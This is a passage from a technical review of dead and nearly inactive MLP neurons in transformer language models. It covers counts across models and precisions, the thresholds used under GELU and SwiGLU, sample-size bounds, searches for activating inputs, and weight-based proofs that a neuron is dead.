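Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, counted the dead neurons in three layers of OPT-6.7B to find out whether quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits, would increase the number of dead neurons.

| Precision | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 23.35% | 0.24% | 0.14% |
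| 8-bit | 23.45% | 0.26% | 0.15% |
| 4-bit | 23.43% | 0.35% | 0.12% |

Singh and Sajjad's results agree with Voita and colleagues' finding that dead neurons are concentrated in the early layers. At full precision, about 3,800 neurons were dead in the first layer, about 40 in the middle layer and about 20 in the last. Voita and colleagues found none in the last layer. The difference may come from Singh and Sajjad's narrower test data, which consisted of five benchmarks of questions, comments and film reviews rather than a broad mix of text.

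The counts barely change with precision, which suggests that small changes to the weights would not activate most dead neurons. However, the totals could also stay nearly constant if about as many neurons switched on as switched off. Singh and Sajjad measured only one OPT size, so their results don't show how the counts change with scale.

The early-layer pattern does not extend to T5. Li and colleagues say that the other MLP layers of T5-Base behave much like the first. Unlike in OPT, the first few and last few layers tend to be the most active per token, and the middle layers are the sparsest. T5 becomes sparser with scale. In a version with 32 layers, many middle layers had less than 1% of their neurons active on a given token. Wider versions activated a smaller percentage of their neurons but a larger number. This resembles the declining activity of live neurons in OPT, but it isn't evidence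 that larger T5 models have more dead neurons. T5-Base is only as wide as OPT-125M, so dead neurons could still appear in larger versions.

Wild and Anderson's six-layer models are more similar to OPT. The first layer had by far the most silent neurons, but some neurons in the second half of the layers were also silent, at least on a batch of 8,192 tokens. In a 14-layer model, very few neurons in the seventh layer were active, so silent neurons may cluster in particular layers instead of declining steadily with depth.

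The live neurons in Wild and Anderson's models behave quite differently from OPT's. In OPT, the layers with the most dead neurons have the least active live neurons. In Wild and Anderson's main model, 13.3% of first-layer neurons were active somewhere in the batch and 4.1% on an average token, so a live neuron was on for about 31% of tokens, compared with 3% in the last layer. Wild and Anderson conclude that the first layer represents tokens through different strengths of a small, shared set of neurons, while later layers come closer to on-or-off features, which is nearly the reverse of what Voita and colleagues describe.

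Part of this disagreement could come from sample size. A neuron that detects a rare word would probably be silent in 8,192 tokens, so Wild and Anderson would count it as unused, which raises the average activity of the remaining neurons. But a larger sample would not remove the very active neurons in the first layer. A layer can evidently have many silent neurons without its live neurons being narrowly specialized. This makes it harder to explain silence as a by-product of giving each pattern its own neuron.

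The trend toward more dead neurons in larger models has less support than the early-layer pattern. Among released models, the evidence for it comes only from OPT, where width, depth, learning rate and batch size all vary between sizes. Wild and Anderson's width comparison in small models is consistent with this trend. The models that Cetin and colleagues trained don't provide a clear test of it, because a penalty on activity caused most of their dead neurons.

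Some newer models use squared ReLU, which outputs the square of z if z is positive and zero otherwise. Researchers could count dead neurons in these models exactly as in OPT, but there seems to be no published count for a pretrained one. Dewulf and colleagues report that squared ReLU gave broadly the same results in their training runs with Muon, but they identify dead neurons by small gradients and updates, not by zero outputs.

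## Measurements of nearly inactive neurons under GELU and SwiGLU

In Nemotron-H-8B, one of the newer models that use squared ReLU, *BitSparse* (2026) found that an average of 92.7% of MLP activations are exactly zero. Most current language models use smooth activation functions instead. In the 1.5-billion-parameter models that Lomeli and colleagues trained, 94.8% of the activation function's outputs were zero with ReLU and 0.0002% with SiLU. Studies differ widely in how they set the threshold for calling a neuron near-dead in models with smooth activation functions.

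### GELU, SiLU and gated neurons

The two common smooth functions multiply the pre-activation z by a number between 0 and 1:

- GELU(z) = z Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution
- SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)).

GELU(z) and SiLU(z) are both close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is very negative. In between, they dip below zero, with GELU reaching a minimum of −0.17 at z = −0.75 and SiLU a minimum of −0.28 at z = −1.28.

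| z | GELU | Slope of GELU | SiLU | Slope of SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.159 | −0.083 | −0.269 | 0.072 |
| −3 | −0.004 | −0.012 | −0.142 | −0.088 |
| −5 | −0.000001 | −0.000007 | −0.033 | −0.027 |
| −8 | −5 × 10^(−15) | −4 × 10^(−14) | −0.003 | −0.002 |

GELU fades much faster. At z = −3, a SiLU neuron still outputs about 35 times as much as a GELU neuron.

*Prox* (2026) describes SwiGLU as the most widely adopted kind of gated layer, and gives Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as examples. A SwiGLU neuron differs from the gated ReLU neurons in Cetin and colleagues' models only in using SiLU for the gate:

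h = SiLU(z) · u.

The second factor, u, is called the up-projection. A large u can partly offset a closed gate. For example, with z = −8 and u = 10, the neuron outputs about −0.027, the same as an ungated SiLU neuron at about z = −5.3. If u is zero, the neuron outputs zero regardless of the gate.

A gated neuron can also produce large outputs of either sign. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) plots one neuron from Gemma 3 4B whose up-projection is positive about as often as negative when the gate is open. The distribution of its activations has a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails, so there is no gap between "on" and "off" where a threshold would naturally go.

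### Why a small gradient may not be enough for recovery

With δ again the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output, the gradients of a SwiGLU neuron on one input are:

- output weights: h δ
- gate weights: (v · δ) u SiLU′(z) x
- up-projection weights: (v · δ) SiLU(z) x

At z = −8, SiLU(z) and its slope are both around −0.0025. The slope for a fully open gate is about 1, so the gate weights get a gradient roughly 400 times smaller, and under plain gradient descent the neuron would move that much more slowly. Adam largely cancels this difference, so a nearly inactive SiLU neuron can move at close to normal speed as long as its gradients stay well above Adam's ε. A GELU neuron at z = −8 can't, because its slope of 4 × 10^(−14) is effectively zero.

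The direction of the gradient is a separate problem, because the slope is negative to the left of the dip. Suppose an ungated GELU neuron is at z = −3 on an input where a higher activation would reduce the loss. Gradient descent lowers z, which raises the activation from −0.004 towards zero but moves the neuron further from positive values. If a lower activation would reduce the loss, z rises, but only towards the dip at −0.75, where the slope is zero. To become positive on this input, the neuron needs a step large enough to overshoot the dip, gradients from other inputs, or a change in the earlier layers. In a gated neuron, the sign of u determines whether z rises or falls, but the dip remains.

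A smooth activation function therefore allows inactive neurons to recover but does not make recovery likely. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues found that inactive neurons also accumulated in ResNet-18 with Leaky ReLU and Swish, another name for SiLU.

### Criteria for calling a neuron inactive

The simplest criterion is the sign of the activation function's output. *Revealing the Parallel Multilingual Learning within Large Language Models* (Mu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) counts a neuron as active if this output is above zero, and in gated models it applies the test to the gate alone. *Soft Reasoning* (2025) uses the same rule for LLaMA. Mu and colleagues argue that GELU and SiLU reduce negative inputs to almost nothing, as ReLU does. That is true for an input of −8 but not for an input of −1, where SiLU outputs −0.27.

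Singh and Sajjad use an absolute threshold instead. In models without ReLU, they call a neuron dead if its activation stays between −0.1 and 0.1 on the whole dataset. They measure the activation function's output, which in a gated model excludes u. Applying the threshold to h would include u, but the result would depend on an arbitrary scale, because doubling a gated neuron's up-projection weights and halving its output weights doubles h without changing the network's output.

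Other studies average a neuron's activity, as the dormancy score does when it compares each neuron with its layer's average. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) averages |h| over the tokens of each prompt to save memory, so a peak on one token can disappear in the average of a long prompt. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes a GELU neuron for which an average would be misleading. The neuron's mean pre-activation on a collection of simple stories is −2.0, where GELU outputs only −0.05, but its pre-activation reaches 3.5 to 3.9 on speech verbs such as "whispered" and "announced".

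Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *ReLU² Wins*, use the length of the vector that a neuron adds to the residual stream, which is |h| times the length of v. This measure doesn't depend on how the weights are scaled. Because average output lengths grow from layer to layer in Llama-2-7B, they don't fix the threshold in advance. They choose the largest threshold that keeps the following error below a set limit:

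error = length of the summed outputs of all neurons below the threshold ÷ length of the layer's whole output.

This error includes the combined effect of many small outputs. A thousand neurons with activations of −0.1 and unrelated output vectors of length 1 together add a vector of length about 3.2, as much as ten such neurons with activations of 1.

The most direct criterion is how much the model's predictions change when the neuron is removed. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tests this by setting the outputs of groups of neurons to zero. Removing universal neurons, which have counterparts in separately trained models, clearly changed the predicted probabilities, while removing the others changed them little. Yet *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) found that universal neurons tend to have a positive pre-activation less often than other neurons in the same layer. Ranking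 neurons by how often their pre-activation is positive could therefore put some of the most important ones near the bottom.

These criteria can give different results even for a neuron whose activation is the same on every token. For example, a SwiGLU neuron with z = −1 and u = 3 on every token has h = −0.81. Suppose its output weight vector has length 0.01, the average |h| in its layer is 0.4, and the threshold for output length is 0.05.

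| Criterion | Value for this neuron | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of the gate | SiLU(z) = −0.27 | Inactive |
| Gate output within ±0.1 | −0.27 | Active |
| Activation relative to layer average | 0.81 ÷ 0.4 = 2.0 | Active |
| Output length | 0.81 × 0.01 = 0.008 | Inactive |

None of these values measures how much the loss would change if the neuron were removed, because that also depends on how later layers use its output.

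### Shares of near-dead neurons

Singh and Sajjad's study of quantization comes closest to counting near-dead neurons in models with smooth activation functions. They tested five such models alongside OPT-6.7B. The table gives the share of near-dead neurons at 16-bit precision.

| Model | Activation function | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | GELU | 21.51% | 0.00% | 0.01% |
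| Llama-2-7B | SiLU, gated | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Mistral-7B | SiLU, gated | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2.5 3B and 7B | SiLU, gated | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

In Phi-2's first layer, the share of nearly inactive neurons was almost the same as the 23.35% of neurons that were dead in OPT-6.7B's. The gated models had almost none, with about six in Llama's first layer and about three in Mistral's. Singh and Sajjad suggest that SiLU is the reason.

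The ±0.1 threshold is much harder for a SiLU neuron to meet than for a GELU neuron. GELU's output stays within ±0.1 whenever z is below about −1.5, while SiLU's does so only when z is below about −3.5 or very close to zero. If z stayed at −2 on every input, a GELU neuron would output −0.05 and count as dead, while a SiLU neuron would output −0.24 and count as alive. Some of the gap between Phi-2 and the gated models could therefore come from the threshold. Recording how often z is positive in each model would show how much.

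The test can also make the opposite error and count a gated neuron as alive even if it never adds anything noticeable to the residual stream, because the test leaves out u and the output weights. The near-zero figures for Llama, Mistral and Qwen therefore show that their gates rarely stay closed in these layers, but many of the neurons could still add almost nothing to the residual stream.

The sample also limits these results. The tests covered only three layers per model, so they would have missed a layer full of silent neurons elsewhere. The text came from the same five narrow benchmarks as for OPT-6.7B. Singh and Sajjad's definition compares one activation per data point with the threshold. If that means one value per prompt instead of one per token, each neuron had far fewer chances to activate than there were tokens.

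No published count for a GELU or SwiGLU model, or for recent Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, appears to be comparable to the OPT count by Voita and colleagues, which covered every layer, several model sizes and millions of tokens of varied text. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* came close by measuring how often each neuron's pre-activation was above zero in two GPT-2 models and Pythia-160M, using 100 million tokens, five times the OPT sample. But it reports the result as a percentile within each layer, which compares neurons with each other and doesn't show how many were never positive.

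Researchers could produce such a count with forward passes alone, as Voita and colleagues did. They would record each neuron's largest output length over the whole sample, then report the share of neurons for which it falls below each of several thresholds, set relative to the length of the layer's output. Using the largest value instead of the average would avoid counting neurons that activate rarely but strongly as near-dead.

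Mixture-of-experts models would need a larger sample because they split each MLP layer into many small ones, called experts, and send each token to only a few. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 8 of 128 experts per token, so an average expert processes one token in 16. In a sample of 20 million tokens, its neurons would be tested on 1.25 million, and neurons in rarely chosen experts on even fewer. The count would also have to separate neurons that are inactive when their expert runs from neurons whose expert never ran.

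### Inactivity on a single token

There is much more evidence on activation sparsity, because developers can save computation by skipping neurons that matter little for the current token. For example, *Efficient LLM Inference using Dynamic Input Pruning and Cache-Aware Masking* (2024) keeps only the largest gated activations for each token and measures how much the score drops on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test.

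Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, kept only the largest activations in each layer, enough to make up a chosen share p of the layer's total absolute activation. They lowered p until accuracy dropped by 1% and called the sparsity at that point critical sparsity. They measured it in Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, Qwen2.5, and LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model that refines a whole passage over many steps instead of writing it word by word.

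| Model | Neurons treated as inactive | Average share per token | Cost of skipping them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B | Gate output not above zero | About 73% | Not tested |
| Llama-2-7B | Short output vector | 70% | About 1% of task performance |
| Mistral-7B | Small gated activation | Up to 50% | 1% on MMLU |
| LLaDA-8B | Small gated activation | 68% | At most 1% of task performance |

The first row comes from Mu and colleagues and the second from Zhang, Song and colleagues. The rows aren't directly comparable because the criteria and test tasks differ. In Llama-2-7B, the combined output of the 70% of neurons with the shortest output vectors was still about 20% as long as the layer's whole output.

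As in T5-Base, high sparsity per token doesn't imply that any neurons are near-dead. If a neuron's gate were open on a random 27% of tokens, the Qwen-14B average, the probability of it staying closed for 100 tokens in a row would be about 2 in 100 trillion.

Szatkowski and colleagues found that critical sparsity tends to grow with model size, and conclude that larger models have a longer tail of neurons that contribute little. But they select this tail separately for each token, so the result doesn't show that the same neurons are always in it. When they measured LLaDA, the share of neurons kept stayed fairly stable over the refinement steps, but the overlap between the neurons kept at the first step and those kept later fell quickly, which suggests that many neurons are in the tail only some of the time. Critical sparsity also depended heavily on the task, ranging from 51% on WinoGrande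 (pronoun resolution) to 83% on PIQA (physical common sense).

### Replacing the smooth function with ReLU

Developers who want exact zeros sometimes take a model trained with a smooth function and replace it with ReLU. For SiLU, the change at any pre-activation is

ReLU(z) − SiLU(z) = |z| / (1 + e^|z|).

The difference is the same for z and −z, never negative, and at most 0.28, so every neuron's activation rises slightly in an ungated model. In a gated model, the change is multiplied by u and can be positive or negative.

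These changes are small for one neuron but add up across a layer. Lomeli and colleagues measured the effect in models with stochastic activations, which use SiLU for a negative pre-activation with probability p. These models used ReLU above zero, so replacing the stochastic activation with plain ReLU changes only the outputs for negative pre-activations.

| Model | p | Loss with the random mix | Loss with ReLU, no further training | Loss if ReLU replaces the mix for the last 5% of training |
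|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.3 | 2.146 | 2.363 | 2.141 |
| 1.5B | 0.5 | 2.145 | 2.507 | 2.148 |
| 3B | 0.3 | 2.006 | 2.257 | 1.998 |
| 3B | 0.5 | 1.999 | 2.889 | 2.002 |

Removing the negative outputs raised the loss by 0.22 to 0.89, and by more when SiLU had been used more often in training. Training with ReLU instead of SiLU from the start raised the 1.5B model's loss by only 0.04. A model trained with small negative activations therefore relies on them, which is good evidence against treating every neuron with a negative gate as inactive.

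Brief further training repairs the damage. The training loss jumps when the activation function changes, then falls quickly, even though the learning rate is by then at most a sixtieth of its peak. In a related 1.5B model, extending the ReLU phase from 5% to 20% of training did not improve the results further.

Switching from SiLU to ReLU can also create dead neurons. Suppose a SwiGLU neuron has z between −2 and −1 on every input in a dataset. Under SiLU, its output is u times a number between −0.28 and −0.24, which may be useful. Under ReLU, it outputs zero and receives no gradient. The number of dead neurons after a conversion is therefore a poor estimate of how many neurons were nearly inactive before it.

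Lomeli and colleagues' test for dead neurons, which looks for near-zero gate weights, would miss these deaths. The ReLU phase lasted only about 2,350 steps at a very low learning rate, so weight decay could shrink a dead neuron's weights by at most about 1%. The absence of near-zero gate vectors after the switch therefore shows that few neurons had been dead for a long time, but some could still have been inactive on all text.

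*Turbo Sparse* (2024) uses dReLU, which applies ReLU to the up-projection as well as the gate: h = ReLU(z) · ReLU(u). If either z or u is negative, the neuron is off and neither set of input weights gets a gradient. With independent, symmetric random weights, the neuron is off on a given input with probability 3/4, so the theoretical limit on the share of born-dead neurons rises from 50% to 75%. For a neuron like the one from Gemma 3, whose up-projection is negative about half the time when the gate is open, the second ReLU would remove about half of the remaining activations.

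In a small test, models with 300 million parameters learned about as well with dReLU as with SwiGLU on 5 billion tokens. The dReLU model's predictions didn't get much worse when 90% of its activations per token were set to zero, while the SwiGLU model's did at 80%. *Efficient LLM Inference using Dynamic Input Pruning and Cache-Aware Masking* found that a larger model converted from Mistral-7B could have more than 90% of its activations removed per token before its MMLU score fell by 1%, compared with 50% for the original. These are again per-token figures, so they don't measure how many neurons in the converted model never activate.

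Richter, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware*, describe a way to get exact zeros without cutting off the gradient. They set activations between −Δ and Δ to zero when the model computes its output, but use a smooth substitute for the slope when they compute gradients:

substitute slope = 1 / (1 + e^(−20(|x| − Δ))).

With Δ = 0.1, an activation of exactly zero still has a slope of about 0.12, so it can grow again. In a compact language model without standard attention, this substitute trained slightly better than a hard cutoff, especially at high sparsity. But the advantage shrinks quickly as Δ grows. At Δ = 0.5, the slope at zero is only about 0.00005.

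## How the count of dead neurons depends on the test data

If a neuron never fires on a sample of text, it is unlikely to fire often on similar text, but it may fire often on text of a different kind.

### How rare a silent neuron's activations must be

If a neuron fires on a fraction p of all tokens, the probability that it stays silent on N independent tokens is (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−pN) when p is small. This probability drops below 5% once pN exceeds 3. So if a neuron is silent on all N tokens, its firing rate is below 3/N with 95% confidence.

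The table gives this bound for the sample sizes of four studies. The last column uses 180 billion tokens, roughly the size of OPT's training corpus.

| Sample | Tokens | Firing rate of a silent neuron is below | Activations still possible in 180 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild and Anderson | 8,192 | 1 in 2,700 | 66 million |
| Li and colleagues | 409,600 | 1 in 140,000 | 1.3 million |
| Cetin and colleagues | about 1 million | 1 in 350,000 | 510,000 |
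| Voita and colleagues | 20 million | 1 in 6.7 million | 27,000 |

Even for the OPT count, the limit is 1.5 activations per 10 million tokens. A neuron that fired 27,000 times on the training corpus could well have learned something from the tokens that activated it.

The 95% confidence level applies to one neuron at a time. To make the same claim about all 36,864 neurons in a layer of OPT-66B at once, we must replace the 3 with 13.5, which raises the upper limit to 6.8 activations per 10 million tokens.

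The bound also holds only for text like the sample. If one million of the 20 million tokens came from legal documents, the bound on a silent neuron's firing rate on legal text would be 3 in a million, which is 20 times looser. The sample provides no bound for kinds of text it doesn't include.

### Why neighboring tokens count for less

Tokens in the same text are not independent, because they share a topic, a language and a style. A neuron that responds to chess notation may fire hundreds of times in one article and never in the next thousand articles. Whether such a neuron is counted as dead depends more on the number of texts in the test data than on the number of tokens.

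Twenty million tokens are only about 9,800 texts of 2,048 tokens. If a neuron fires in none of them, this shows that it fires in fewer than one text in 3,300. The training corpus would contain 88 million texts of this length, so the neuron could still fire in 27,000 of them. At 200 activations per text, it would fire 5.4 million times, compared with 27,000 times at one activation per text. The same problem affects neurons that respond to position. For example, a neuron that fires only on the first token is tested only once per text.

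Measurements in ReLU models show that nearby tokens activate many of the same neurons. *ReLU Strikes Back* (2023) found that about half of all neurons in OPT-6.7B stayed unused over the first 150 tokens of a Wikipedia text. An average token activates only 3% of the model's neurons. If every neuron fired independently at that rate, just 1% would be unused after 150 tokens. *ReLU² Wins* reports a similar overlap in models with a billion parameters. When about 7% of neurons were active per token, about 30% of them had also been active on the previous token.

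These comparisons can't show how much activations cluster within texts, because some neurons fire more often than others. If half the neurons in a layer never fired and the other half fired independently on 6% of tokens, half would still be unused after 150 tokens, even without clustering. Comparing 150 consecutive tokens with 150 tokens from different texts would distinguish clustering from differences in firing rate. If the difference is large, the number of tokens in a sample greatly overstates how much evidence it provides that a neuron is dead.

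### How the count falls as the sample grows

No one seems to have published a curve of the number of dead neurons in a large pretrained model against sample size over millions of tokens. The closest measurements are by Wild and Anderson, who recorded activity in their six-layer model over one token, one sequence of 512 tokens and a batch of 16 sequences. The table gives the share of neurons that were silent.

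| Layer | Silent on one token | Silent on 512 tokens | Silent on 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.9% | 87.8% | 86.7% |
| 2 | 93.2% | 28.3% | 20.7% |
| 3 | 92.9% | 41.2% | 29.0% |
| 4 | 93.6% | 45.8% | 27.0% |
| 5 | 97.4% | 49.3% | 13.9% |
| 6 | 97.0% | 42.0% | 4.4% |

Using 16 times as much text activated hardly any more neurons in the first layer, but it cut the number of silent neurons in the last layer by a factor of more than nine. The first-layer figure may therefore be close to the number of dead neurons, while the figures for the last two layers mostly reflect that 8,192 tokens are too few.

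If each further 16-fold increase in text reduced a layer's silent share by the same factor as before, a sample of 20 million tokens, as large as the one for OPT, would leave about 84% of neurons silent in the first layer and 0.4% in the fifth. This is a rough extrapolation, and two points can't establish a trend, but they do show that the correction for sample size can be negligible in one layer and very large in another.

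Plotting the count against sample size helps distinguish completely dead neurons from rarely active ones, because dead neurons never drop out of the count. The count keeps falling as the sample grows if many silent neurons activate only rarely, and levels off if most are completely dead. But a curve that is flat over the sizes tested may still fall when a larger sample includes a new kind of text.

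*Deja Vu* (2023), which presents a system for skipping inactive neurons, reports that the number of neurons used by at least one text in a batch grows more slowly than the number of texts. It suggests that activations follow a power law, with a few neurons accounting for most of them and many neurons rarely needed. The slow growth is weak evidence for this, because even if all neurons fired equally often, each text added to the batch would tend to activate fewer neurons that weren't already in use.

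*Polar Sparsity* (2025) directly contradicts the OPT count. It simulated a batch of 10,000 samples from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and reports that OPT's early layers came close to using all of their neurons. It concludes that these neurons are not dead. But WikiText-2 should leave more neurons silent than the sample Voita and colleagues used, because it is smaller and narrower. It contains only about two million tokens, a tenth of their sample, which included Wikipedia among other sources.

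The two studies may have examined different models. *Polar Sparsity* gives neither the model size nor the exact share of active neurons for this test, and the 350M model has no dead neurons. Including or excluding the marker at the start of each text could also matter, because many OPT neurons fire mostly on this marker. Voita and colleagues excluded it when looking for token detectors, but do not say whether they also excluded it when counting dead neurons. Repeating both counts on the same checkpoint, with and without the marker, would probably resolve the disagreement.

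Recording the first token that activates each neuron in a finished model gives the count of dead neurons at every sample size in one pass over the test data. Cetin and colleagues kept a related record during training, the last time each neuron was active, but they report deaths only over single training steps.

*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a related measure during training, the recovery rate. This is the share of features dead in one window of 10 to 50 million tokens that fire in the next window. The paper prefers these long windows because it considers counts within a single batch noisy, as they often include rare features. A finished model's weights are fixed, so the same calculation on two samples would measure only how many apparently dead neurons respond to rare inputs.

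The number of neurons that fired exactly once can be used to predict how many more would fire on additional text. If n₁ neurons fired exactly once in a sample of N independent tokens, we can expect about n₁/N neurons to fire for the first time on the next token. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which biologists use to judge how many species they have not yet seen. With 500 such neurons in 20 million tokens, another million tokens of the same kind would activate about 25 new ones. Tokens from the same text are not independent, so it is safer to count texts instead of tokens.

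### Changing the kind of text

In the best test so far, Dewulf and colleagues found that the domain of the test data had almost no effect on the number of dead neurons. They tested Rnj-1, an 8.3-billion-parameter model with GELU-gated layers, on two collections of web text, one of code, and one of mathematics.

Dewulf and colleagues tested a model with 524,288 neurons on four datasets and found between 5,626 and 5,633 dead neurons on each. Of all the neurons they identified as dead, 99.7% were dead on all four datasets. In the first layer of Laguna-XS.2, a mixture-of-experts model, about 28.5% of neurons were dead on each dataset, and these were nearly always the same ones. They conclude that the dead neurons contribute little in general, rather than specializing in features that some datasets lack.

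This is evidence against the capacity reading, but the definition of "dead" limits it. Dewulf and colleagues froze the weights and accumulated gradients over 1,000 steps. They called a neuron dead if its input weights would receive an unusually small update from the Muon optimizer and its average activation was below 5% of the layer's median. A neuron that fires strongly on very rare tokens can meet both conditions. The result may also not extend to more unusual inputs, because web pages, code and mathematics are standard training data. Dewulf and colleagues describe the analysis as preliminary.

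*Sharing Matters* seems to point the other way, since fewer than 10% of the neurons that were inactive on one example of a fact-probing task stayed inactive on all of them. But the researchers translated each prompt into ten languages and counted a neuron as inactive if its activation on the last token was zero or negative in all ten. Their main model, BLOOMZ-7B, uses GELU, so a neuron they counted as inactive could still have a nonzero output.

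The inactive neurons still affected accuracy on XNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Setting them to zero, about 77% of all neurons, lowered accuracy in English from 53.8% to 36.6%. Setting a random 75% of neurons to zero lowered it to 36.0%. Removing neurons that output zero on every token would have changed nothing, so the inactive neurons must have had some effect, either through small negative outputs or because they were active on earlier tokens.

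The fact-probing test is also narrow, since all 348 items test knowledge of a country's capital. One prompt per item and language gives each neuron 3,480 tests on nearly identical sentences. When the researchers checked every token of an input instead of only the last, fewer than 0.8% of the inactive neurons stayed inactive. The different words within a prompt activated more neurons than the last tokens of thousands of similar prompts, so variety can matter more than sample size.

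The language of the text can also change a neuron's activity. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compared activations in Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia in each of seven languages. It identified 2,972 neurons whose activations in one language differed clearly from those in the others. Replacing the activations of one language's neurons with their average from the other languages mainly harmed predictions in that language.

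Some of these neurons affect the model's output when their activations are negative. Earlier methods, which measure how often an activation is positive, found no set of English neurons whose removal had a measurable effect. Removing the set found by the new method raised the model's loss on English Wikipedia by 1.47. A count based on the sign of the gate could therefore list useful English neurons as inactive, even on English text. The study did not count silent neurons, so it doesn't show how many of them would activate on text in another language.

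Chat formatting may also affect the count. Chat formats mark the beginning and end of each turn with special tokens that ordinary text doesn't contain, and a neuron that responds only to these tokens would look dead on any amount of web text. No published study appears to have compared counts on plain text with counts on chat-formatted text.

### Searching for an input that activates the neuron

Instead of waiting for a rare input to turn up, one can search for it. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, developed a method that looks for short prompts that activate a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. It starts from eight prompts of 12 random tokens and repeats three steps 300 times:

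1. Use the gradient to find, for each position in a prompt, the 512 tokens that look most likely to improve its score. The score is the neuron's activation minus a penalty for unlikely text.
2. Create 32 variants of each prompt by replacing one token at a time.
3. Keep the best variant for each of eight penalty strengths, which range from almost ignoring fluency to strongly favoring it.

In Pythia-12B, this method showed that a neuron responding to "for example" also responds strongly to the misspelling "exmaple". Finding that trigger in ordinary text would have required a very large sample.

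Nobody appears to have published such a search for dead neurons. A dead ReLU neuron's activation has no gradient on any of the random starting prompts, so the search would have to maximize the pre-activation instead, which has a gradient on both sides of zero. This would also help with GELU, whose slope is negative or practically zero for most inactive neurons.

If the search finds a prompt that activates the neuron, the neuron is not completely dead. But the prompt may be gibberish that no user would write. Thompson and colleagues treat a prompt as ordinary text if its average cross-entropy under the model is below about 6, which is two standard deviations above the average for 12-token passages from the Pile.

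A failed search proves much less than a successful one, because the result can depend on the starting prompt. When Thompson and colleagues ran the method 60 times on the same neuron from different random prompts, the highest activation in a run varied from 2.4 to 10.2. Running the search on live neurons that fire very rarely would show how often it misses an input that is known to exist. If it found a trigger for 95% of those neurons but only 2% of the silent ones, most of the silent ones would probably be completely dead, assuming that any triggers they have are no harder to find.

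This also takes a lot of computation. One run evaluates 76,800 prompts, or about 920,000 tokens, for a single neuron. Testing all 25,800 dead neurons in a layer of OPT-66B this way would take 24 billion tokens, while a sample of 20 million tokens tests every neuron in the model at once. Testing a few hundred randomly chosen dead neurons would be enough for an estimate.

### Proving from the weights that no input can activate a neuron

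For some neurons, the weights alone can prove complete death. The proof uses layer normalization (LayerNorm), which limits the length of the vector that an MLP layer receives. If r is a token's residual stream vector with d entries, the layer's input is

x = g ⊙ u + β, with u = (r − mean of r) ÷ (standard deviation of r).

Here g and β are learned vectors, called the gain and the shift, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Inserting x into the neuron's pre-activation gives

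z = (g ⊙ w) · u + c, with c = w · β + b.

Only u depends on the input. Its entries add up to zero, so subtracting the mean of g ⊙ w from each of that vector's entries does not change the product. Let q be the result, the gain-scaled and mean-centered input weights. The squares of u's entries average at most 1, so u is no longer than √d. The product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths, and therefore

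z ≤ √d ‖q‖ + c.

If √d‖q‖ + c is negative, no input can activate the neuron, whatever the earlier layers do. For example, if d = 4,096, ‖q‖ = 0.05 and c = −4, the input-dependent part is at most 64 × 0.05 = 3.2, so z is at most −0.8 and the neuron is completely dead.

With c = −1 instead, the bound is 2.2, which leaves open whether any text activates the neuron. The bound allows u to point in any direction, including exactly along q, but the model can only produce vectors that result from actual token sequences. The neuron activates only if u · q exceeds 1, which requires a cosine of at least 0.31 between u and q. For a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, the cosine has a standard deviation of 0.016, so 0.31 is 20 standard deviations from the mean. Directions in a trained model are not random, though, so some text might still produce a u close enough to q.

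The bound will therefore miss many neurons that are completely dead. It works best for neurons with small input weights and strongly negative biases. Weight decay can produce this combination if it acts on a dead neuron's weights but not on its bias. Suppose c consists only of a bias of −4 and ‖q‖ is 0.1. The bound is then 6.4 − 4 = 2.4, but after decay halves the weights, it falls to −0.8, which proves that the neuron is dead.

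The first MLP layer allows a tighter test because its possible inputs are easier to list. The residual stream there is the sum of a token embedding, a position embedding and the output of one attention block. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors that depend only on single tokens and their positions. Adding up the largest contribution each part can make to r · q gives an upper limit on r · q. If this limit is zero or negative and c is negative, the neuron is completely dead, even if the general bound is positive.

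The method is of little use for many newer models. Their normalization often has no shift, and their MLP layers have no biases, so c is zero and the bound is positive for any neuron with a non-zero q. OPT has a shift and biases, so it is a good candidate, but no one seems to have published a count of the OPT neurons that meet the condition.

### What to report with a count

A percentage of dead neurons is hard to interpret or compare without the following information:

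- the sources and languages of the text, with the number of tokens and separate texts from each;
- the length of the texts, any chat formatting, and whether activations on start markers count;
- the activation threshold, and whether it applies to the largest value or an average;
- the count for each layer at several sample sizes, along with the number of neurons that fired only once or in only one text;
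- the overlap between the neurons that are dead on different kinds of text.

For models with LayerNorm and biases, the report should also give the number of neurons that the weight bound proves completely dead. Researchers who searched for activating inputs should state how often the search succeeded on live neurons that rarely fire. The remaining silent neurons are best described as dead on the sample, with an upper limit on their firing rate calculated from the number of texts.

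## Experiments that remove, reset or fine-tune inactive neurons

Researchers delete silent neurons, give them new weights, or train the network further and record which ones switch on. These experiments test whether the network would work less well without those neurons, which counting them does not show.

### Removing silent neurons

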